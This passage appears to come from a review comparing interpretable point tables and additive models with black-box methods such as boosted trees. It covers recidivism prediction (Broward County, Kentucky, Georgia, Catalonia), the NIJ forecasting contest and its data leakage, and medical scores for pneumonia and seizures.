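A 30-year-old with three prior arrests, one for a misdemeanour, scores 1, so the table predicts no new arrest. A 45-year-old with six prior arrests, including one for a misdemeanour, scores 2, so it predicts a new arrest. Among prisoners whose records were set aside for testing, the table predicted an arrest for 76.6% of those who were rearrested and 44.5% of those who were not. Since 59% of all the prisoners were rearrested, about 68% of the table's predictions would be correct, compared with 59% for predicting an arrest every time.

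The next table gives the AUC of SLIM and three other methods on each outcome.

| Arrest within three years for | Share arrested | SLIM | CART | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drug offence | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
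| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

SLIM stayed within 2 points of boosted trees on five of the six outcomes, where a point means 0.01 of AUC, or one more pair in every hundred ranked correctly. On the sixth, fatal violence, it trailed by 8 points, but chance could account for part of that gap because only about 240 of the prisoners were arrested for it, about 80 of them in the test group. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients stayed within 2 points of boosted trees on all six outcomes, which is consistent with Tollenaar and van der Heijden's work.

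CART scored at least 16 points below boosted trees on every outcome except arrest for any offence, and an analyst who had compared only these two methods would have attributed the gap to transparency. When the outcome was rare, CART and C5.0, another established tree method, often predicted that nobody would be arrested. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this happened because these methods choose one question at a time, not because they use trees. The random forest, a black box that averages many trees, failed in the same way on fatal violence and nearly did on sexual violence. Even for arrest for any offence, C5.0 reached 0.72 only with far more rules than a person could take in.

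SLIM's AUC of 0.72 for any arrest combines 19 versions of its point table. The researchers refitted each method 19 times, changing the weight given to missed reoffenders relative to false alarms, to produce stricter and more lenient versions. A court that adopted only the table above, and used only its yes-or-no answers, would get an AUC of 0.66.

### What matching COMPAS shows

The best-known results in this field compare very short models with COMPAS. One is the CORELS rule list for Broward County, which uses only age, sex and prior offences. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) give the list with slightly narrower age bands than the version printed earlier, and don't recommend that courts use it. According to Wang and colleagues, the team behind CORELS found in 2018 that COMPAS was no more accurate than very simple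 models based on age and criminal history. Dressel and Farid reported much the same that year for a formula with two inputs, whereas the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items.

In Wang and colleagues' results for Broward County, COMPAS predicted any new charge within two years with an AUC of 0.631. A point table with three yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scored 0.605. These scores are ordinary for such tools. Six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 in a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) summarize in *Man and Machine*.

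COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and it may not be complex at all, so this result may not show a simple model beating a complex one. Rudin and colleagues note that Northpointe's reply to their criticism described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. The company's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of five quantities, including age and history of violence, and the score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. Dressel and Farid's attempt to reconstruct COMPAS also pointed to a roughly linear formula.

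If a transparent model matches COMPAS's accuracy, a court has good reason to reject the secret formula, because the secrecy adds no accuracy. But the match is only weak evidence about whether complex models predict better than simple ones. The same is true of most comparisons with tools in actual use, since nearly all of them rest on classical statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working tool based on advanced machine learning, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board.

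### Boosted trees in Broward County and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test against models that are known to be complex. They used data on 250,778 people from Kentucky and about 1,950 from Broward County, the subset of ProPublica's file for whom they could also calculate a PSA score. In each place they predicted 12 outcomes, covering six kinds of new charge over both six months and two years. In Kentucky a charge counted only if it led to a conviction. In Broward any new charge counted, because the file had no information on later convictions.

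They fitted four kinds of transparent model: CART trees, RiskSLIM point tables, Explainable Boosting Machines, and "additive stumps". Additive stumps add up a weight for each threshold a person crosses, such as having three or more prior arrests. They split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set.

Their list of black boxes includes penalized logistic regression and another linear method, because they consider a linear model with dozens of inputs hard to read. These were often the best "black boxes" in Broward, which can blur the comparison, so the table below leaves them out. It shows the AUC of the best transparent model minus the AUC of random forests or XGBoost, whichever was higher, in points. A plus sign means the transparent model was ahead.

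| New charge | Broward, two years | Broward, six months | Kentucky, two years | Kentucky, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Violent | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Drug | −0.6 | −2.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Property | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Felony | +0.8 | +1.5 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Misdemeanour | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The Broward County results show no sign that black-box models predict better. The best transparent model scored higher than the best black box in five comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. The data could not have revealed a small advantage, because a model's AUC typically varied by 2 to 5 points from one test part to another. Choosing the best of four transparent models but only two black boxes also slightly favors the transparent models.

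Kentucky's results are much steadier, and XGBoost came first on all 12 outcomes there. The paper says the differences are smaller than the uncertainty, but that is hard to reconcile with its own figures. For any new charge within two years, XGBoost scored 0.759 and the Explainable Boosting Machine 0.751, while each model's score varied by only 0.003 or 0.004 between test parts. The 12 outcomes overlap, so they are not 12 independent tests, but XGBoost is unlikely to have come first on all of them by luck.

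XGBoost's lead is still very small. It ranked 759 of every 1,000 pairs correctly, and the Explainable Boosting Machine, the additive model, ranked 751. Tuning may explain some of the gap. The Explainable Boosting Machine was slow to train on so many records, so the researchers tried only one group of settings for it in Kentucky, compared with six for XGBoost.

The winning transparent models may still be hard for a person to follow. An Explainable Boosting Machine may have a curve for each of the 40 or so inputs, plus terms for pairs of them. The additive stumps model for two-year recidivism in Kentucky, which scored 0.748, is closer to something a clerk could use because it has only 28 yes-or-no items. CART scored 0.746 there, but the researchers let its trees grow between five and ten questions deep, and a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints.

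### Reading a point table, and what it costs

The shortest models lost more. RiskSLIM, which resembles SLIM but produces probabilities, made these two tables for any new charge within two years:

| Broward County | Points | Kentucky | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under | 1 | Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanour charges | 1 | Three or more prior arrests | 1 |
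| A charge within the last three years | 1 | Five or more prior arrests | 1 |

In both places, the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − score)), so scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0% and 73.1%.

A hypothetical defendant is 28, was charged last year, and has five prior misdemeanour charges and three prior arrests that ended in convictions. In Broward, this person gets all three points, for a risk of 73.1%. In Kentucky, the same record gets two points, for a risk of 50%. If the defendant were 38, the Broward risk would fall to 50%, but the Kentucky risk would stay the same because the Kentucky table ignores age.

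Anyone can check the arithmetic in a RiskSLIM scoring table, and a defence lawyer could dispute a single item and see exactly how that changes the score. But the Kentucky table sorts a quarter of a million people into four groups using only the number of prior arrests, so it can't rank people within a group. Its AUC was 0.708, about 0.05 below XGBoost's and slightly below the PSA's 0.711. Across all 12 Kentucky outcomes, RiskSLIM's AUC was 0.027 to 0.069 lower than XGBoost's.

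In Broward County, RiskSLIM scored 1.4 to 5.7 points below the better of random forests and XGBoost on every outcome, although many of those gaps could be due to chance. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that RiskSLIM did as well as the best black boxes there.

More records would probably not help in Kentucky. For each two-year outcome, at least four of the five rounds of training produced the same point table, so the estimation error described in the previous section must be small. The loss comes mainly from the form of the model. An agency could recover most of it by accepting a longer table, since the 28-item model came within about 1 point of XGBoost. The researchers also limited the search for the tables by first cutting the candidate items to between 12 and 20 and then giving the solver 1,000 seconds.

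### Moving a model to another place

The same study shows that where a model comes from can matter more than what kind of model it is. Wang and colleagues trained models in one place and tested them in the other, using only the inputs that both datasets share. These are the AUCs for any new charge within two years:

| Trained in | Tested in | Explainable Boosting Machine | RiskSLIM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
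| Broward | Broward | 0.663 | 0.622 | 0.659 |
| Kentucky | Broward | 0.612 | 0.568 | 0.617 |
| Kentucky | Kentucky | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.757 |
| Broward | Kentucky | 0.704 | 0.649 | 0.689 |

Moving a model between Kentucky and Broward lowered its performance by 4 to 7 points, several times the 0.7-point gap between the Explainable Boosting Machine and XGBoost in Kentucky. The drop affected both transparent and complex models. Age is one likely reason, since the risk of a new conviction in Kentucky peaked in the early to mid 30s, while the risk of a new charge in Broward peaked between 18 and 29.

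However, the models from Broward also learned from far fewer people, which would have weakened them anywhere, and the two datasets define a new offence differently. The experiment can't separate the effects of distance, sample size and these definitions.

The transparent models that beat COMPAS in Broward County may have done so partly because they were trained on the county's own records. All nine kinds of model trained on Kentucky data scored 0.619 or less in Broward, below the 0.631 of COMPAS. COMPAS also seems to have been built for people on parole, whereas the county was using it for people awaiting trial.

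### Larger gaps and mixed verdicts

A study of parole in Georgia found a bigger advantage for black boxes. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used records of 25,835 people released between 2013 and 2015, which a US government agency had published for a forecasting contest. Its models predicted whether each person would commit another crime within three years, as 58% did. On 7,807 people held back for testing, XGBoost, a black-box model, had an AUC of 0.81. The best transparent model, a logistic regression that drops weak inputs, scored 0.77, and a decision tree with 64 endpoints scored 0.74.

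With that many people in the test, a gap of 4 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. XGBoost's yes-or-no predictions were right 74% of the time, and the logistic regression's were right 71% of the time. A neural network scored only 0.76, so complexity alone did not produce the gain.

Ingram and colleagues did not try a modern additive model, which may have exaggerated the gap. In Kentucky, plain logistic regression trailed XGBoost by 1.4 points on two-year recidivism, and the Explainable Boosting Machine recovered almost half of that. We can't tell from Ingram's study whether the same would have happened in Georgia. The inputs are also unusual. The tree relied most on the share of days a person had been employed while on parole, followed by the number of jobs held. A parole board deciding whether to release someone can't know either, so the result applies better to supervising people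 after release.

Reviews of the wider literature don't settle the matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods "mixed". They suggest that machine learning gains most from data with many inputs and non-linear patterns, while crime records usually contain a few facts such as age and past offences. They cite a well-known 2018 bail study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained boosted trees, mainly to compare simulated release decisions with those of real judges rather than to compare boosted trees with a point table.

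Some of the highest scores reported for black-box models would probably not be matched in other settings. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko et al., 2025) reviewed 38 studies of black-box models that predict violence. The reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but the reviewers judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and only three had tested a model on data from another place or period. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten violent cases per input, which makes it easy to mistake chance patterns for real ones. Only one study, by Wang and colleagues, carried out every step the reviewers required.

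Because Kozhevnikova and colleagues deliberately excluded transparent models, their review can't show which kind predicts better. They do advise using black boxes only on large and complex datasets. They point to a 2024 study of sexual reoffending in Austria in which a random forest did not outperform logistic regression, though its data included only 46 reoffenders.

### A prison tool in Catalonia

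The newest comparison concerns RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner, including some that can improve during a sentence, such as education. An outside audit had recommended replacing it with CatBoost, a form of boosted trees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested that advice by comparing CatBoost with a point table made by SLIM.

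They assembled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as were used to build RisCanvi. The outcome was a return to prison within five years to serve a new sentence. They trained the models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, which is closer to real use than a random split. They also constrained both new models so that progress in prison could never raise a person's score.

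| Model | Correct among those who returned | Correct among those who did not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 15.7% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost | 87.9% | 53.4% | 70.7% |
| SLIM | 83.0% | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 point tables | 68.9% | 72.2% | 70.6% |

SLIM came within a point of CatBoost on later prisoners. CatBoost had been 2.3 points ahead on the training records, so most of its lead did not carry over. Singh and Castillo conclude that the results undermine the case for replacing RisCanvi with a model as complex as CatBoost.

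RisCanvi did far worse than either, but it is itself a logistic regression, so this result doesn't show that simple models beat complex ones. RisCanvi was trained on much less data. It also flags very few people, and a lower cut-off would have identified more of those who returned to prison. Because the study evaluates only yes-or-no predictions, it doesn't show how well RisCanvi ranks prisoners by risk.

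### When equally good models disagree about a person

How often tied models disagree about a person depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could be wrong about the same 30%, in which case they always agree. They could also be wrong about entirely different people, and then they would disagree about 60%. Singh and Castillo worked out how bad this can get for a larger collection. If a large pool of models has an average error rate of e, two models picked at random must agree on at least roughly this share of people:

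1 − 2e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 30%, that guarantees agreement on only 58% of people.

In practice, Singh and Castillo's models agreed much more often. They collected 78 point tables with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Two tables picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019, even though they assigned widely varying points to each fact. For nearly 70% of people, all 78 tables agreed. Earlier researchers often found more disagreement, including on the COMPAS records. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements about progress and error rates may have ruled out many of the models that would have disagreed.

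For the remaining 30% or so of prisoners, the prediction depended on which table the prison happened to choose. Most of them were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the tables produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single SLIM table, this policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people, but would miss about 77 more who later returned to prison (last row of the table above). Whether that is a good exchange depends on how one weighs a needless restriction against a new crime.

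A black box can also be one of many models that perform equally well. With a point table, though, a prisoner can at least see which items determined the score.

### What past records cannot settle

These studies are not fully independent. The CORELS list, the comparisons with COMPAS and half of Wang and colleagues' results all come from the same Broward County file. Rudin helped to develop CORELS, SLIM and RiskSLIM and is an author of both large comparisons in which they did well. The Catalan study matters partly because outside researchers reached a similar result on new data, but the Georgia study, also by outside researchers, did not reach a similar result.

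The Broward file also has known faults. Barenstein found that it kept too many reoffenders, which inflated its overall reoffending rate to 45.1%. The rate in Wang and colleagues' smaller sample was 45.5%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if the same mistake caused it, the percentages in their Broward point table are too high.

A tie also applies only to the data the models were given. The records of prisoners released in 1994 contain almost nothing on education and nothing on employment, and fewer than 14% of prisoners had a usable entry for drug treatment. Converting every input to yes or no may have removed detail that a complex model could have used. When Zeng and colleagues put the original numbers back, most results barely changed, but one black-box method improved by 7.7% on fatal violence. Richer records might help black-box models more than transparent ones, as the Georgia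 results hint, or they might help both equally.

Arrests are a poor measure of crime, but the near-ties between transparent and black-box models do not seem to depend on them, since they also appear with convictions in Kentucky and new prison sentences in Catalonia. Those outcomes are flawed too. Singh and Castillo describe people who finish one sentence and then return to prison for a crime they committed before that sentence began. A careless researcher would count them as reoffenders.

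Finally, court decisions at the time shaped the records. Judges in Kentucky saw PSA scores while the state was collecting this data. If a judge kept someone in jail because of a high score, that person had less opportunity to commit a new offence, so a correct prediction could appear in the records as a false alarm.

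## Open forecasting competitions

In most published comparisons, one research team fits every model and may take more care over its favourite. A contest reduces that problem because each team works on the method it believes in. The organisers release one set of records with the outcomes and a second set without them, and invite anyone to predict the missing outcomes. Teams can't adjust their models to fit outcomes they haven't seen, and prizes for accuracy encourage them to use whatever works. If black boxes have a large advantage in predicting reoffending, a contest is a good way to detect it.

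The weakness of contests is that they reward anything that improves the score, including quirks in the data that no parole office could use.

### Forecasting arrests in Georgia

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a Recidivism Forecasting Challenge that attracted more than 70 teams. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, which used the same Georgia parole records as Ingram and colleagues' study. Teams received full records for about 18,000 people and made forecasts for the other 7,807. In the first round, they estimated each person's probability of arrest for a new crime within a year. The organisers then removed everyone who had been arrested, and the teams forecast the second year, and later the third, for those who remained.

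The accuracy prizes were based on Brier scores, with separate rankings for men, women and the average of the two. Students, small teams and large teams competed in separate categories. According to insideHPC's *Can Data Scientists Produce Fair and Accurate Recidivism Forecasts?* (2021), there were 114 prizes, and winners had to report which variables mattered and, where they could, which types of model did best.

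The table shows scores for men. In the second row, each man's predicted risk is the average arrest rate for similar people in the training records, grouped by whichever combination of age, race and gender worked best. Each gain is the percentage reduction in the Brier score from the row above.

| Forecast | Year 1 | Gain | Year 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone (coin flip) | 0.2500 | | 0.2500 | |
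| Best table of averages | 0.2100 | 16.0% | 0.1865 | 25.4% |
| Fourth-placed small team | 0.1922 | 8.5% | 0.1685 | 9.6% |
| First-placed large team | 0.1900 | 1.1% | 0.1542 | 8.5% |

The coin flip is a very weak baseline, because only 31% of the men were arrested in the first year and 25% of the remainder in the second. Predicting the average rate for men for every man scores 0.2146 in year 1 and 0.1881 in year 2. The winning forecasts reduced that error by 11% in year 1 and 18% in year 2, so most of the uncertainty about who would be arrested remained.

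White and colleagues suggested that the winners' lead over the tables of averages showed the value of more advanced algorithms. But the tables used at most three facts about each person, while the teams had 33 in the first round and 48 in the later ones. A simple model with all those facts might have beaten the tables too.

### What the winners built

Three years later, the institute was much more favourable to simple models. In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 reports from winners outside the student category. Seventeen teams used methods based on decision trees, ten used neural networks, seven some form of regression and three other classifiers. Seventeen combined several approaches. The reviewers found no single best method, concluded that simpler models had performed about as well as complex ones, and suggested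 that practitioners focus on simpler models with transparent results.

The methods in the review don't fit that conclusion very well. The tree methods it lists are all boosted trees or random forests, not single trees that a person could read. The review mainly compared winning entries with one another, so it shows that different black boxes often scored about the same. It also acknowledges that it could not test whether models with fewer variables would do as well.

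A model that its team called "simple" could still be a black box. Guerrera and Rieksts (2022), in *CATBOOST Models for the Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, compared their submitted model with a "simple" version that left out an extra layer of forecasts. Both were boosted trees. For men in year 1, the simple version scored 0.1912 and the submitted one 0.1913.

Better evidence comes from teams that tried both regression and boosted trees on the same data. Zopluoglu's team came third among large teams in year 1, and *Forecasting Recidivism* (Zopluoglu, 2022) later scored each of the team's models on the contest's test records. For men, five XGBoost (boosted-tree) models scored between 0.1909 and 0.1923, and two penalized logistic regressions scored 0.1916 and 0.1920. The contest's winning score of 0.1900 was less than 1% better than the 0.1916 from the better regression.

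Other teams found much the same. Porter and Mohler (2022, *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*) got the same score, 0.192, from linear regression, logistic regression and XGBoost in their own tests on first-year data. Circo and Wheeler (2022, *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*) won the small-team prize for predicting men's recidivism in year 2 with XGBoost. They report that a penalized logistic regression did nearly as well, although it would not have placed in the top five.

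These near-ties suggest that, in the first year at least, curves and combinations of facts added little to a weighted sum. They don't show that a short point table would have predicted as well, because Zopluoglu's regressions were too large to work through by hand. One started from 644 inputs, and the other included 1,540 terms for pairs of inputs.

### The gap in the second year

White and colleagues treat all the winning reports as equally good, partly because participants at a meeting of winners said that scores often differed only at the fifth or sixth decimal place. Some did. In year 3, the top two large teams averaged 0.13048 and 0.13052. But Circo and Wheeler put the typical difference at the third or fourth decimal place, and the official results from the National Institute of Justice show a much larger one in year 2. These are the prize-winning scores for men:

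| Place | Large teams, year 1 | Large teams, year 2 | Small teams, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1900 | 0.1542 | 0.1658 |
| 2nd | 0.1907 | 0.1552 | 0.1670 |
| 3rd | 0.1910 | 0.1619 | 0.1679 |
| 4th | 0.1913 | 0.1631 | 0.1685 |
| 5th | 0.1914 | 0.1638 | |

In year 2, the drop from second to third place among large teams was 0.0067, about three times the entire spread of winning scores in year 1. The review's appendix reports the 8.5% gap between the best and worst winners. It estimates that this is equivalent to starting with perfect forecasts for 4,718 men and changing about 270 of them to 50%, and it judges the gap too small to matter in practice. That is hard to accept, because the gap is about four-fifths as large as the fourth-placed small team's whole improvement over a table of averages. Treating the gap as negligible would imply that most of the benefit of building a model is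 nearly negligible too.

The fourth-placed small team, however, used a random forest (Tsui, Chen and Shen, 2022, *NIJ Report, Team VT-ISE*), so the gap is between black-box models and does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent one. Boosted trees alone cannot explain the leaders' advantage either. Circo and Wheeler scored 0.1658 with them, Guerrera and Rieksts scored 0.1631, and Zopluoglu scored 0.1671 with a single XGBoost model on mostly default settings.

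### Clues from after the forecast date

A more likely explanation is the information teams received after the first round. It described each person's time on parole, including the share of days employed, the number of jobs per year and the results of drug tests. The organisers withheld these facts in the first round because a parole officer would not know them on the day of release. But each value was an average over up to three years of supervision and stayed the same in both later rounds. A team forecasting arrests in year 2 was therefore using figures that partly described year 3.

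An arrest can cut supervision short, and the averages in the data can reveal how long supervision lasted. Walthers, who came second among large teams for men in year 2, turned percentages back into fractions in *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2021). If a person's share of positive marijuana tests is 0.048780, the closest simple fraction is 2/41, so the person probably took at least 41 tests. A share of 0.333333 is 1/3, which could come from only three tests. If the first person's tests were 25 days apart on average, 41 tests would take about 1,025 days, or nearly three years, which makes it unlikely that an arrest ended this person's parole in year 2.

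TrueFit won the year 2 category for men. The team's report, *Recidivism Forecasting with Multi-Target Ensembles* (Lander and Wolfinger, 2022), describes very large collections of boosted trees combined with neural networks. The boosted trees "vastly outperformed" the neural networks and other smooth models in years 2 and 3. The report suggests that the trees were probably better at recovering hidden quantities such as the number of drug tests or the total length of employment. A tree can assign very different risks to a share of 0.0488 (at least 41 tests) and a share of 0.0500 (possibly only 20), whereas a smooth curve assigns them almost the same risk.

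Lander and Wolfinger also acknowledge that the extra decimal places may have indicated when a person reoffended, since a large number of drug tests would show that someone had stayed crime-free for longer. So all three suspected causes seem to have worked together. The later averages contained information about the outcome, and the leading teams used it either by reworking the inputs, as Walthers did, or by choosing models flexible enough not to need reworked inputs.

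Neither report includes a test of the models with the clues removed, so it is unknown how much of the gap this explains. Some of the new information was also legitimately useful, since a person's employment during the first year could help predict arrest in the second. But in year 1, when nobody had these averages, Lander and Wolfinger's winning entry was only 1.1% better than the fourth-placed small team's. Walthers warned that anyone using such data in practice would need separate figures for each forecast, covering only what had happened before it was made. The same doubt applies to XGBoost's 4-point lead in Ingram and colleagues' study, which used the same employment figures.

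Porter and Mohler found that nobody in the training data with missing employment figures had been arrested. They thought this was possibly due to leakage, meaning that information about the outcome had slipped into the inputs. There were 534 such people in the training records and 274 in the test records, and the team set the forecast for all of them to zero. The team still scored only 0.1638 for men in year 2, so this pattern alone can't explain the leaders' results.

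A regression can also exploit leaked information, but readers can see this in its weights. Duddon Evidence to Policy Research Team's *Predicting Recidivism in Georgia Using Lasso Regression Models with Several New Constructs* (2022) prints every weight in its models. In the model for Black men, a missing figure for jobs per year lowers the score by 0.31, while the next largest reduction, for having no gang affiliation, is 0.08. A reader would have reason to ask why missing data lowers the score so much. Porter and Mohler, however, noticed such a fault while building an entry that relied mostly on boosted trees, so transparency isn't the only way to catch one.

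### No prize for transparency

Among these reports, the Duddon entry came closest to being a transparent winner. It placed fourth among small teams for men in year 3, with a score of 0.1534. The best small team scored 0.1524 and the best large team 0.1463, though the large teams could again exploit the supervision averages. Duddon's models add up weights and convert the total into a probability, so someone with enough time could check a forecast by hand. But the model for Black men has 103 variables and the one for white men has 60, far too many to keep in mind. A court might also object to using a different formula for each race.

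Few teams had any reason to try something shorter. Apart from accuracy, the only prizes were for combining accuracy with a measure of racial fairness, which multiplied two numbers:

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap between Black and white false positive rates)

A false positive was a forecast of at least 50% for someone who was not arrested. Circo and Wheeler realized they could eliminate the gap in false positive rates between Black and white parolees by capping every forecast just below 50%, so that the model never predicted an arrest and both rates were zero. They placed in this category in years 1 and 2. Porter and Mohler used the same method for women. The cap reduced accuracy only slightly because few forecasts exceeded 50%, but it did not change how the models ranked Black and white parolees below 50%.

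The teams built their models to meet the contest's criteria, which did not include being understandable to people. White and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future contests give credit for simplicity and interpretability. No short point table was among the winners, but this is therefore weak evidence that one could not have competed. In a later blog post, Wheeler guessed that simple regression weights would probably not have placed in the contest but would have worked well enough to use instead of the winning model. The contest did not test that guess.

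### Family outcomes and credit

Unlike the Georgia contest, the earlier Fragile Families Challenge included a simple model for comparison. In the challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of 4,242 US families to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables, collected between birth and age nine. The simple model was a regression that used just four: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

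*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) found that even the best entries were only slightly better than this four-variable model and were not very accurate. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, they reduced squared error by about 20% for school grades and material hardship, and by only about 5% for the other four outcomes. The winning forecasts for men in Georgia fall in the same range, at 11% and 18%.

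This is stronger evidence for simple models than the Georgia contest, because the organisers chose the small model in advance and scored it on the same hidden outcomes. The result is consistent with a noise floor, but a few thousand families is a small sample for learning from 13,000 variables, so complex models might gain more from a larger study.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a different kind of contest, giving entrants records of about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fail to repay and explain the predictions. The organisers expected teams to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin's team entered a transparent model. It sorted the facts about each applicant into groups, calculated a risk for each group, and combined these into an overall risk.

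The team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), reports that the model was as accurate as neural networks. The entry did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate award. Because the judges were assessing explanations and the team made the accuracy comparison itself, this contest is weaker evidence about prediction than the other two. It does show that a team asked to explain a black box may not need one.

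## Medicine and other tasks with tabular data

Recidivism could be an unusually easy case for transparent models, though Rudin and her co-authors argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that such models are not generally less accurate than black boxes. Medicine is a good test of this because hospitals keep large tables of measurements and outcomes, and a bad prediction can kill a patient.

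### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

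The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some asthmatic patients home without that care.

The networks had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

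Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They also tried it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. There they trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 facts each and tested on 100,823 patients from the following year. These are the AUCs:

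| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, one curve per fact | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with some pairs of facts | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and tied with boosting on readmission. The table leaves out the neural networks from the 1990s, but the paper says they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

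The additive model learned the asthma pattern too. Because asthma has its own term, a doctor can see the problem and set the term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The other terms showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. AUC can't reveal such faults because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that repeats the asthma pattern ranks them more accurately. Correcting the pattern could therefore lower the AUC but make the model safer to use.

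How much a reader can check depends on the model's size. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon, while the readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues explained the larger model by taking three patients and showing the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This explains individual predictions well, but a dangerous pattern could easily go unnoticed among thousands of terms.

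### A point score for seizures

The 2HELPS2B score is closer in size to the point tables for recidivism. Some hospital patients have seizures that show up only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, so doctors need to know whom to monitor and for how long. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM, the algorithm that produced the Broward and Kentucky point tables, to build the score from 5,427 recording sessions.

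| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| A past seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may themselves be seizures | 2 |

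A patient with a past seizure and isolated spikes has a 2HELPS2B score of 2, which means a 27% risk of seizure. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals, 22% of whom had a seizure during monitoring.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
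| Share who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The average calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers had set. The score slightly understated the risk at every level above zero. Its AUC fell very little, from 0.819 on the original patients to 0.804 on new ones. The drop was several times as large for the recidivism models transferred between Kentucky and Broward County.

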